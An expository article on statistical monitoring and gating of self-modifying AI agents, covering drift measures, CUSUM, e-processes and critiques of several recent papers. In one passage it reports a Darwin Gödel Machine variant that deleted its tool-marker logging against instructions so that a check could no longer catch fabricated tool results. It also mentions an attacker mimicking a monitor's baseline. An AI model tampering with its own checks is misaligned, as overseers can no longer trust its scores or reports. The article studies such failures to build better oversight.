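# Monitoring self-modifying AI agents: behavioural drift, causal validity and stability

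## What a self-modifying agent changes, and what a monitor must find out

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that changes its own prompts, memory, tools, code or weights and carries those changes into later tasks. Most such agents combine a large language model with a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools and memory around the model and the control code that connects them. The weights are the numbers inside the model that are set during training. Monitoring such an agent means finding out how its behaviour differs after a change, what caused the difference, and what a long series of changes leads to. The methods come from statistics, causal inference and control theory.

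### One cycle of change

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of the field, write the agent at step *t* as a state with four parts:

Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

Θ stands for the model's parameters; M for memory and context, including instructions in a prompt; T for tools and skills; and W for the workflow that routes the work, including control code. Anything the agent writes into these parts during one task can affect its behaviour in a later one, so "past events become future causes", in the survey's words.

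Suppose a company runs an agent that resolves software tickets. It reads a bug report, edits the code, runs the tests and closes the ticket. Its instructions are in a file that it is allowed to rewrite. In one month it resolves 80% of its tickets. It then reads the logs of its failures, adds a rule to the file telling it to reproduce the bug before changing any code, and resolves 90% the next month.

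The incumbent is the version of the agent in use before the rewrite. Its work leaves a trace, which an evaluator scores. The evaluator may be a test suite, a second model acting as judge, or people. The agent uses the trace and the scores to draft a candidate, which is a modified version of itself. A gate is whatever procedure accepts or rejects candidates. The incumbent stays in use unless the gate accepts the candidate, which then becomes the new incumbent, closes the next tickets and drafts the next rewrite.

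Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study this cycle for agents whose language model stays fixed. They count an adoption as reliable only if the candidate's expected reward over all the tasks users bring is higher than the incumbent's. Candidates usually come from failures, and a gate that tests only those failures can miss damage elsewhere. On 100 tickets, a rewrite that repairs 15 of the 20 old failures but breaks 5 of the 80 old successes also produces a 90% success rate.

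### Code, memory and weights in real systems

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known agent that rewrites its own code. It began as a simple coding agent with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The underlying language model stayed frozen. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a version of the agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That version read its own test logs, proposed a feature and wrote it into its own Python code. Any new version that compiled and could still edit code entered the archive, whether or not it had improved. Many of the edits were mundane, such as viewing a file by line, replacing one string instead of overwriting the whole file, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose among them. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues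 from real Python projects, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine remains a research system, and its creators did not deploy the resulting agents in real development work. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists it as a paper at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and it now has several successors. In the original system, people wrote the procedure that generates ideas for self-improvement, and the agent could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too, while keeping the evaluation fixed. Scores have also risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects later results of 56.7% and 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. Different language models produced these results, so the increase does not measure progress in self-modification alone.

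The AI company Anthropic offers developers a process called dreaming, which revises an agent's memory. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Dreams*, a dream reads an agent's memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store that merges duplicates and replaces stale entries. The old store is unchanged, so a developer can inspect the new one and discard it. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the launch on 6 May 2026, and the feature is still a research preview. Developers can let updates apply automatically or review them before they take effect (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026), so the customer decides whether this agent has a gate.

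*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model helps update its own weights. The model reads a passage, writes out implications of it, and is then briefly trained on those sentences. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy serves as the reward that teaches the model to write better training data. Accuracy on these questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. SEAL is a research method with public code. It has no gate on its updates. *STABLE* (2025) identifies this as a key limitation, because successive updates can overwrite what the model learned earlier, and adds a gate.

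Some of these changes are easier for a monitor to inspect than others. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, observes that a person can read and undo a prompt edit, can read a memory without knowing how strongly it steers the agent, and can judge a weight change almost entirely by behaviour. In a small experiment, he changed an agent's self-description from careful to decisive, let the agent accumulate memories under the new description, and then restored the old one. A judge model scored the decisiveness of the agent's answers at 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained. The experiment covered only one model family and five tasks. The memories also came from users who rewarded speed and confidence, and no condition exposed an agent with the original description to those same users, so some of the remaining shift may be due to the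 users rather than the edit.

### Change, cause and settling

Drift is a change in the distribution of an agent's behaviour relative to a stated reference, so an improvement also counts as drift. The success rate alone can miss it, because the ticket agent could keep its 80% and start editing files that have nothing to do with the ticket. Language models also vary from run to run, so the same version will score differently on two batches of tickets. A monitor must therefore find out whether the agent's behaviour on comparable tickets changed after the rewrite by more than this ordinary variation.

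Finding the cause requires knowing how the old instructions would have performed on the second month's tickets, which nobody observed. A laboratory experiment can make this kind of comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran the original and the evolved agent code on 200 benchmark tasks, using the same language model for both. The success rate rose from 23.0% to 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini, and from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Commercial claims are often much harder to interpret. Anthropic's launch post for dreaming credits it with a roughly sixfold rise in completion rates in tests by Harvey, a customer that uses the agents for legal work, but does not describe the comparison.

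A well-established effect may have a more mundane cause than it first appears to. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, agents learned to predict whether a conference would accept a paper, and the median test score rose from 0.0 to 0.710. But the first agent scored zero because its output was in the wrong format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early gain came from learning the format.

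Settling concerns how behaviour changes over later rewrites. Having added its rule about reproducing bugs, the ticket agent may next add an exception for small bugs, then an exception to that exception. After fifty rewrites, its behaviour may stay close to one way of working, swing back and forth, or gradually become something nobody intended. Assessing a single rewrite correctly does not show which will happen. The best lineage in the Darwin Gödel Machine run included two versions that scored worse than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56, but later surpassed them all. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and let each new version replace the last, one poor modification made later improvements harder. The ticket agent has only a file and no archive, and any drop in its performance affects real customers' tickets.

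### Why monitoring built for a fixed model falls short

In ordinary model monitoring, a team records what a model's inputs and outputs look like at release and raises an alarm when live data move away from that record. This works because the model itself does not change, so a persistent shift points to a change in the users, the data or the surrounding software.

When an agent modifies itself, each accepted candidate becomes the standard for the next comparison. If a gate tolerates a loss of one percentage point per rewrite, ten rewrites can lower the score by ten points without a single failed check. Comparing every version with a fixed earlier one, called the reference version, reveals the cumulative loss. But the people in charge want the agent to change, and the distance from the reference version mixes intended changes with unintended ones. Old records also become less useful as the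 agent changes. During training in the SEAL experiments, the reward for an update depended on the model's weights at the time, so Zweiger and colleagues scored updates only on the current model instead of reusing results from earlier ones.

The agent's past output also shapes its next inputs. A hasty patch from the ticket agent leads to a new ticket, and a note it stores in March affects how it reads a bug in April. Most simple statistical tests assume that observations do not influence one another, an assumption that fails here. Some systems also do not pause between versions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which rebuilds its own tools while working on a problem, so there is no obvious point at which to compare its behaviour before and after a change.

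A self-modifying agent may also be able to alter how it is evaluated. Zhang and colleagues found this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop its language model from inventing tool results, such as the output of a test it had never run. Their check inserted special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran, then looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they could only be imitations. One version reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that logged the markers, against instructions, so the check could no longer detect invented results, which the model still produced. This happened even though the checking code was hidden from the agent, and this kind of gaming occurred more often when the researchers left the code visible. A monitor that read only the scores would have ranked this version as the best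 of the run, ahead of one that scored 1.67 without tampering.

In other systems, the evaluator changes by design. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer that supplies extra scores evolves together with the coding agent, though a full benchmark run follows. Because both the agent and the reviewer change, a higher reviewer score can mean better work or a more lenient reviewer.

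### False alarms, missed changes and confounding

A false alarm occurs when a monitor reports a change that did not happen. A missed change occurs when it fails to report one that did. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real change of a given size. Power is low when the monitor has few tickets to compare, so the absence of an alarm is then weak evidence that the agent is stable. Suppose the ticket agent improved from 80% to 90%, and the company compares 100 tickets from each version using a standard test with a 5% false alarm rate. The test will detect the improvement in only about half of such comparisons. Detecting it in four out of five takes about 200 tickets per version, even if tickets do not affect one another.

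Frequent checking creates the reverse problem of false alarms. If an agent never changes, twenty independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of raising at least one alarm. Picking the best of many candidates has a similar effect, because the top score tends to reflect luck as well as ability. In its run on Polyglot, a benchmark of coding tasks in several languages, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored its candidates on a 50-task subset. The starting agent scored 14.0% on the subset and the selected agent scored 38.0%, but on the full benchmark they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The starting agent did no better on the subset than on the full benchmark, so the selected agent's lower full-benchmark score looks like the result of luck in the selection, overfitting to those 50 tasks, or both.

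More data reduce the role of chance but do not remove confounding, where some other factor influences both which version was in use and how well the work went. Suppose the agent resolves 95% of easy tickets and 65% of hard ones under either set of instructions. In the first month half the tickets are easy, and it resolves 80%. In the second month five in six are easy, and it resolves 90%, even though the rewrite had no effect. If the company logged the difficulty of each ticket, it can compare the two versions on tickets of equal difficulty. Otherwise difficulty is an unmeasured confounder, and collecting ten thousand more tickets would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Self-modification adds another problem when an agent rewrites its instructions after an unusually bad week. It will probably do better the next week whatever it wrote, because an unusually bad week is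 usually followed by a more typical one.

Two unrelated statistics in this field share the name "e-value". One measures evidence against a hypothesis, for instance that the new version succeeds no more often than the old. Its running form, the e-process, stays valid however often someone checks it. If the hypothesis is true, an e-process that starts at 1 has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The other, the sensitivity E-value, measures how strongly an unmeasured confounder would have to be associated with both the version and the outcome to explain away an observed ratio of success rates. With enough tickets, the company's e-process could climb into the thousands even if an unrecorded shift towards easy tickets accounted for the entire gain.

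## Detecting a change in behaviour after a modification

The most direct way to monitor a self-modifying agent is to record what it does before and after a modification, then test whether the two records differ. The records may contain tool calls, written answers, costs, or successes and failures. The test requires neither the agent's own account of the change nor an understanding of how the change works, so the same monitor works for a rewritten prompt, a new memory store or updated weights. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) make a general case for this approach in *Machine Psychometrics*. They argue that an AI system's behaviour shows stable regularities, and that researchers can measure these without first deciding what kind of mind, if any, lies behind them.

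Watching behaviour can also reveal changes that a test suite misses because nobody predicted them. When one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted the code that logged its tool markers, its score rose to the maximum, but the markers also disappeared from its logs. Comparing those logs with its parent's would have shown the difference.

Comparing two records of an agent's behaviour requires a measure of how far apart they are and an estimate of how far apart they would be by chance if the agent had not changed.

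### Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Suppose the ticket agent has three tools, which read files, edit files and run code. Before the rewrite, 70% of its tool calls read files, 20% edit them and 10% run code. The rewrite tells the agent to reproduce each bug first, and the shares become 50%, 20% and 30%. Call the old distribution P and the new one Q.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P is

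KL(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where qᵢ and pᵢ are the shares of tool *i* in the two distributions. For each action, the logarithm measures how much more likely the new version is to take it than the old one. The sum is the average of this quantity over the actions that the new version takes. Here it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.161. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural, and the bit when its base is 2.

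This measure depends on the order of comparison, and reversing the order gives a KL(P‖Q) of only 0.126 nats. It also becomes infinite if the new version uses, even rarely, a tool that the old one never used.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

For the ticket agent, the midpoint M is 60%, 20% and 20%. The old distribution diverges from it by 0.0386 nats and the new one by 0.0305, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.035 nats, or 0.050 bits after dividing by ln 2. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and at its maximum, ln 2 nats or 1 bit, when they have no action in common. If someone draws one action at random, with equal chance from either version, the divergence is the average information the action provides about which version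 took it. One bit would identify the version every time, so a single tool call from the ticket agent provides very little information about which version made it.

Many tool calls can still establish that behaviour changed. Even two samples from an unchanged agent will differ a little, so their divergence will be above zero. To test for a change with *n* calls from each version, an evaluator can multiply the divergence in nats by 4*n* and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution. With 100 calls from each version, an unchanged agent would produce a divergence of 0.035 nats or more in about one comparison in a thousand. With 20 calls from each, it would do so in about one in four. The calculation assumes that the calls are independent, but calls made while working on the same ticket usually are not, so the evidence is weaker than the number of calls suggests.

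Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, use this divergence as part of a drift score. Their framework gives an agent a set of explicit rules, called a contract, and compares its recent actions with those in a reference session where it followed the rules. The default score is 0.6 times the agent's shortfall in following its rules plus 0.4 times the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The ticket agent's change in behaviour would add 0.4 × 0.050, or 0.02, to its score. If it replaced every action with a new one but still followed its rules, the score would rise by only 0.4.

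### The 0.877 threshold in Qualixar OS

A monitor that measures divergence needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and a badly chosen threshold can disable the monitor. Qualixar OS, a platform for running teams of AI agents, uses language models as judges to score the agents' work. According to Bhardwaj (2026), the platform compares each judge's current distribution of scores with an earlier reference and suspends the judge from voting if the Jensen-Shannon divergence exceeds 0.877. If at least half the judges exceed the threshold at the same time, the platform recalibrates them using a held-out set of evaluations.

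The paper does not state the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms the divergence cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.693), so the alarm could never go off. Base 2 seems more likely, because Bhardwaj and colleagues give the same measure a range of 0 to 1, which is its range with base 2. The platform's public source code would show which base it uses.

The threshold of 0.877 is very high even in base 2. The divergence in bits cannot exceed the share of probability on which the two distributions differ, so they must overlap by less than 12.3% to reach the threshold. A judge that at first approved 98% of the work it reviewed and later rejected 98% of similar work would have a divergence of 0.859 bits, which is too small for the platform to suspend it. If judges gave one of three possible scores and the platform compared two samples of 100 independent scores, a threshold of about 0.022 bits,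 roughly a fortieth of the published one, would keep the false-alarm rate at 5%.

The origin of the number is also unclear. Bhardwaj attributes it to his earlier paper and describes a calibration across 18,000 agent sessions, but the abstract of that paper, *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026), reports results from 1,980 sessions. Qualixar OS writes the threshold as Θ, but in the contract framework Θ denotes a reliability index combining rule-following, stability, the number of violations and performance under stress. Higher values of that index are better, and 0.877 would be an ordinary result. A value of the reliability index may have been used as a limit on divergence by mistake, although none of these papers confirms this.

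### Kernel two-sample tests for text

Most of an agent's output is text, which does not fall into a few categories. Monitors therefore usually convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers produced by a language model so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They then test whether the embeddings from before and after the modification come from the same distribution.

A kernel two-sample test answers it by comparing similarities. A kernel is a function that scores how alike two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

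k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which equals 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. If x and x′ are texts from the old version, and y and y′ are texts from the new one, the test statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If nothing has changed, texts from different versions are as alike as texts from the same version, and the terms cancel. Suppose the average similarity is 0.62 among the old agent's patch descriptions, 0.60 among the new agent's, and 0.55 between the two groups. The statistic is then 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, the statistic is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical.

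A permutation test shows whether 0.12 is more than chance would produce. The analyst pools all the descriptions, shuffles the labels "old" and "new", and recalculates the statistic, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values reach 0.12, the difference is significant at the usual level. The test needs no formula for the distribution of text, but it assumes that the labels would be interchangeable if the agent had not changed. This assumption fails if the tickets are harder in the second month or if one customer sends a run of related tickets. Keeping each customer's tickets together when shuffling deals with the related tickets, but dealing with the change in difficulty requires comparing similar tasks.

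The kernel also determines which changes the test can detect. If σ is very large, the test mostly compares the average positions of the two clouds. It can miss an agent that starts making half its descriptions much shorter and the other half longer, because the average may stay the same. If σ is very small, almost all texts look dissimilar, and the test needs far more data.

### Watching continuously with CUSUM

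The comparisons above work on two complete batches. In deployment, tasks arrive one at a time, and a modification may take effect late, for instance after the agent has accumulated memories under its new instructions. The statistician E. S. Page developed the cumulative sum method (CUSUM) in the 1950s for problems of this kind.

Suppose the ticket agent normally fails on 2% of tasks, and its owner wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 6%. Each task gets a score, equal to the logarithm of how much more likely its outcome is at the higher rate. A failure scores ln(0.06/0.02), or about +1.10. A success scores ln(0.94/0.98), or about −0.042. If the change happened at task *k*, the evidence for it at task *t* is the sum of the scores from *k* to *t*. Nobody knows *k*, so CUSUM uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum. It does not have to search through all of them, because the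 maximum follows a simple rule:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)

Here ℓₜ is the score of the latest task. Whenever the sum would fall below zero, the method discards every earlier starting point and restarts the sum from zero.

At a failure rate of 2%, the average score is about −0.019 per task, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At 6%, the average is about +0.0267, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two failure rates. With an alarm threshold of ln 1000, or 6.91, detection takes about 6.91/0.0267 ≈ 260 tasks. The agent will have failed on about 15 of them, instead of the 5 expected at a 2% failure rate.

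The threshold also limits false alarms. If the failure rate stays at 2%, the average wait for a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 1,000 tasks, though a standard approximation gives an average above 50,000 for these rates. Raising the guaranteed wait tenfold adds only about 86 tasks to the detection time, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the guaranteed wait.

### E-processes, Ville's inequality and e-detectors

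An ordinary significance test assumes that the amount of data was fixed in advance. Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that such tests are not valid for "a team that watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good". E-processes remain valid in that situation.

An e-process can be understood as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. The gambler starts with 1 unit. For the hypothesis that the agent fails on at most 2% of tasks, the wealth triples after each failure and shrinks to about 96% of its value after each success. These factors are the likelihood ratios 0.06/0.02 and 0.94/0.98. The average factor is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94/0.98) = 1 at a failure rate of exactly 2%, and it is below 1 at any lower rate. The gambler cannot expect to make money if the hypothesis is true, so great wealth is evidence against it.

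Ville's inequality gives this evidence a scale. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α:

P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

To see why, suppose many gamblers each start with 1 unit and stop as soon as their wealth reaches 20. Their average wealth at stopping cannot exceed 1. If more than one in twenty reached 20, those gamblers' wealth alone would push the average above 1.

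The argument holds as long as the chance of failure on the next task, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 2%. The tasks need not be independent, so the argument suits agents whose past work affects their later tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the same reasoning to certify the reliability of groups of agents, and their test wrongly granted a certificate in at most 4.71% of cases, whichever permitted bet it used. The condition is stricter than an average failure rate of 2%. If hard tickets arrive in clusters and temporarily push the chance of failure to 5%, the wealth can rise even though the agent has not changed.

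Estimating the baseline rate creates a similar difficulty. Ten failures in 500 reference tasks give an estimate of 2%, but they are compatible with a true rate between roughly 1% and 3.6%. If the true rate is 2.5%, the gambler's expected wealth grows by about 1% per task, and a false alarm becomes much more likely. Setting the baseline near the upper end of that range guards against this but slows detection.

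A single e-process is also slow to detect a change that comes late, because the gambler loses money while the agent works normally. After 2,000 normal tasks, the typical wealth is about e⁻³⁸. If the failure rate then rises to 6%, the gambler needs about 1,500 more tasks to reach a wealth of 20, compared with about 110 for a gambler who starts at the moment of the change.

An e-detector solves this by starting a new e-process at every task and adding them up. If nothing changes, each e-process has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected total after *t* tasks is at most *t*. The average total when the alarm sounds is likewise at most the average number of tasks until then. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 tasks. CUSUM tracks the largest of these e-processes on a logarithmic scale, and it has the same guarantee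 because the largest can never exceed the total.

The guarantee is weaker than the one from Ville's inequality because an e-detector that runs for long enough will probably raise a false alarm, and the threshold controls only how often this happens on average. A company that knows exactly when its agent changed can start a new e-process at that moment and keep the stronger guarantee for that comparison.

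E-detectors also make it easy to monitor many kinds of behaviour at once. The average of ten e-detectors is itself an e-detector, even if the ten measures are closely related. The company could track failures, file deletions and eight other events this way. If only one of them changes, its e-detector has to reach ten times the threshold to bring the average up to the threshold. For the rise in failures from 2% to 6%, this adds about 86 tasks to the wait.

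### SAHOO and the Goal Drift Index

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built a monitor for language models that repeatedly improve their own answers. Its Goal Drift Index combines four measures of the distance between the current answers and the original ones:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

The semantic part is based on the angle between the embeddings of the original and current answers. The distributional part measures how far the distribution of recent embeddings has moved from the original one. The structural part tracks changes in format, such as length and the number of lines, and the lexical part is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between word frequencies. The reference is always the initial version.

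Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the alarm threshold of 0.44 to match human judgements of which answers had drifted. They report using 18 calibration tasks with three rounds of improvement each, for 54 observations, but elsewhere they mention only six tasks. Either sample is small for fitting four weights and a threshold.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 63 coding problems, 63 mathematics problems and 63 questions designed to test truthfulness. For up to 20 rounds, the model received a prompt based on the scores of its previous answer and tried again. Quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in coding, from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, and from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthfulness. The average drift index was between 0.320 and 0.354 in the three areas, below the threshold. The answers broke none of the explicit rules for coding and mathematics, but those in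 the truthfulness tasks contained 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications.

These results do not show that the monitor helped, because Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same tasks without it. They call the comparison with unmonitored improvement "implicit" and predict that an unmonitored run would drift more. The index rose in the first few rounds and then levelled off, which might happen even without the monitor when a model keeps revising its answer to the same problem. The results also include no test of the index against human judgements on new tasks, so its rates of false alarms and missed changes are unknown.

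The paper is inconsistent about how long the runs lasted. One passage gives the share of tasks that converged, meaning their quality stopped changing, as 27.5%, but gives the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5%. In a figure caption, the share that did not converge is 72.5%. The analysis of lost gains covers 3,780 rounds, or 20 for each of the 189 tasks, even though a task should have stopped once it converged, after about eight rounds on average. These inconsistencies make the claims about long-term stability hard to assess. The experiment also differs from the self-modification discussed here, because the model revised its answer to one problem and did not carry a lasting change into other tasks.

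### The Recursive Governance simulation

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a monitor for AI agents at financial institutions. The monitor records the reasoning an agent writes before acting and converts each record into an embedding. The average of the embeddings collected during validation forms a baseline, called the Golden Path. The monitor compares this baseline with the average of the latest 100 embeddings from live use. The drift is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages, so it is zero when they point in the same direction.

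If the drift moderately exceeds the threshold, a human reviewer looks at a sample of the agent's recent reasoning. If it exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, or a review stays open too long, the system takes the agent offline.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the monitor on 17 simulated agents, without using a language model. They generated random 128-dimensional vectors to stand in for the embeddings, and shifted the vectors of seven agents by a large amount. The monitor separated the two groups completely. The ten normal agents had drift values between about 0.6 and 0.9 times their thresholds, while the altered agents had values between 3.3 and 8.3 times theirs.

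This result depended on the method used to calculate the null distribution, the range of drift values that an unchanged agent produces by chance. A common method splits the validation data in half and measures the distance between the halves. For the highest-risk agents, which had 500 validation samples, the half-split compares two averages of 250 samples each. In live use, the monitor compares an average of 500 samples with an average of 100. The variance of the difference is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 in the half-split, but to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in live use. An unchanged agent therefore shows about 50% more drift in live use than in the half-split. In 128 dimensions, drift values vary by only about an eighth around their average, so almost every normal agent exceeds a threshold set from the half-split. In the simulation, a test designed to flag 5% of normal high-risk agents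 flagged about 90% of them.

Narayanan and Nagaraj solved this by imitating the live comparison. They repeatedly drew one set of 500 samples and another of 100 from the validation data, with replacement, and measured the drift between the two averages. They set each threshold from 1,000 such draws. Drift in the three normal high-risk agents had been above 1.2 times the old threshold, but was between 0.70 and 0.83 times the new one. The half-split had caused the opposite error for low-risk agents. Because they had only 50 validation samples, it compared two averages of 25 samples, which made the threshold too high, and one of the altered agents received only a mild warning.

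The simulation shows why the null distribution matters, but it is weak evidence about how the monitor would perform on real agents. The artificial shift was large, and the random vectors were independent, unlike a real agent's successive tasks. The monitor raised no false alarms on ten normal agents, but that result is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 26%. The drift measure also uses only averages, so it can miss a change that makes reasoning more varied without changing the average.

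Narayanan and Nagaraj designed their system for agents that change only with permission. It computes a digital fingerprint of each agent's instructions and suspends the agent if the fingerprint changes unexpectedly. A new version of the underlying language model invalidates the baseline and requires a complete revalidation. These rules would halt the ticket agent after every rewrite, and a high-risk agent would need another 500 validation samples for each new baseline.

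### Rare failures, slow drift and the meaning of a shift

Changes in the rate of rare failures take many tasks to detect. If the rate of serious failures rises from one to five in 10,000 tasks, a CUSUM with the threshold used above needs about 17,000 tasks to detect the change, by which time the agent will have caused eight or nine serious failures. A run of 300 tasks without a failure is still compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

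A detector designed for a larger change can miss slow drift. The CUSUM for a rise from 2% to 6% has a negative average score at any failure rate below about 3.7%. If the rate rises to 3.5%, the agent fails 75% more often than before, but the sum keeps falling back to zero and an alarm depends on a chance cluster of failures. A detector designed for a rate of 3.5% would need about 1,500 tasks to detect the rise. An agent that rewrites itself every 100 tasks would go through about fifteen versions in that time, so the alarm would not show which version was responsible. It is also difficult to control losses spread over many versions by checking each version separately.

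A monitor can also miss a change because it measures the wrong features. If it records only the share of the ticket agent's calls that go to each tool, and not their order, an agent that runs code after editing a file can look the same as one that runs it first to reproduce the bug. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* rates 15 agents on twelve measures, because a single success rate can hide differences in consistency and in how agents respond to disturbances. Monitoring only outputs may also miss a change. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications but for different reasons, which someone could later exploit. Monitoring the agent's written reasoning might reveal this, but they acknowledge that this reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and that an attacker who knew the baseline could try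 to stay close to it.

The size of a shift in behaviour is a poor guide to how harmful it is. The ticket agent's move from 70%, 20% and 10% to 50%, 20% and 30% is what its owner would hope to see after telling it to reproduce bugs. With enough data, every method in this section would still report the change, and such alarms on agents that still work take up reviewers' time. Suppose instead that the rewrite leaves the agent's habits almost unchanged, except that one tool call in a thousand deletes a customer's files, which the old version never did. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then about 0.0005 bits, a hundredth of the value for the harmless change. A rule that reports any action absent from the reference record would catch the first deletion, if the agent's logs record deletions separately from edits.

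## Testing each modification before it is kept

The main argument for a gate is that rejecting a harmful change does less damage than finding it later. If a rewrite raised the ticket agent's failure rate from 2% to 6%, customers would experience about ten extra failures before the CUSUM detector described above raised an alarm. The agent would also keep storing memories and drafting new rewrites while under the harmful one, so restoring the old instruction file may not undo the harm. A gate can test the same rewrite on copies of old tickets, so no customers are affected if it fails.

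Gates also make it easier to establish whether a rewrite caused a difference in performance, because a gate can run both versions of the agent on the same tickets. Ticket difficulty then affects both versions equally, and the rewrite is the only systematic difference between them.

Many self-modifying agents already apply a crude test to each change, keeping it whenever the new version scores higher than the current one on a small validation set (tasks reserved for comparing versions). *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this greedy rule on small language models that rewrote their own prompts for school mathematics problems. The rule accepted between 13 and 21 changes per run, even though the models' answers varied from run to run and no large improvement was available. A check on separate problems classed 72% to 100% of those changes as useless or harmful, and the smallest model's accuracy fell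 by 4.9 percentage points.

### Proof in the Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter test in *Gödel Machines* (2003). His machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its initial software contains axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself and a utility function, which can be any goal the designer chooses. In *2006* (2007), an overview of the history and future of AI, Schmidhuber adds that the axioms can include probabilistic knowledge of the environment. A proof searcher works systematically through pairs of proofs and programs until it finds a proof that the paired program would raise utility.

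The proof must show that the new code is better than the old and that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for a different rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal, because the proof would have failed if a better alternative had been worth waiting for. This optimality is relative to the axioms and the chosen utility function.

Nobody can write such axioms for the ticket agent, because the effect of telling it to reproduce bugs first depends on billions of weights and on bugs that customers have not yet reported. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the name and the idea of self-rewriting code, but it evaluates its changes by benchmark scores instead of proofs.

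### Evidence in the Statistical Gödel Machine

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) keep the rule that a change must be justified, but accept statistical evidence as the justification. Their framework, SGM, limits the probability of ever accepting a candidate that does not improve on the current version. Improvement here means a higher expected score on a stated distribution of tasks, a narrower criterion than Schmidhuber's comparison of entire futures.

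The agent can choose its candidate by any method, such as screening many drafts on development tasks. The gate then freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule, the method of sampling tasks and the statistical test. It reserves an error allowance, α, for this attempt and records it permanently, then runs both versions on fresh tasks.

Each task gives a paired difference X, the candidate's score minus the incumbent's. For the ticket agent, X is +1 if only the candidate resolves the ticket, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. The gate uses these differences to update an e-process, the gambler's wealth introduced in the previous section:

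E = (1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂) … (1 + λXₙ)

The betting fraction λ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.2, each ticket that only the candidate resolves multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and each ticket that only the incumbent resolves multiplies it by 0.8. The gate accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 1/α. If the tickets run out first, the gate keeps the incumbent.

Each attempt uses up its allowance whether or not the candidate passes. One suitable schedule gives attempt number *k* an allowance of δ/[k(k+1)], where δ is the total. If δ is 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the tenth about 0.00045, so the wealth must reach 40, 120 and 2,200. The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the allowances never total more than δ, however long the gate runs. Testing three candidates in one round counts as three attempts, and an interrupted test still counts as one.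 Otherwise, an agent could crash any test that was going badly and get another chance at a lucky result.

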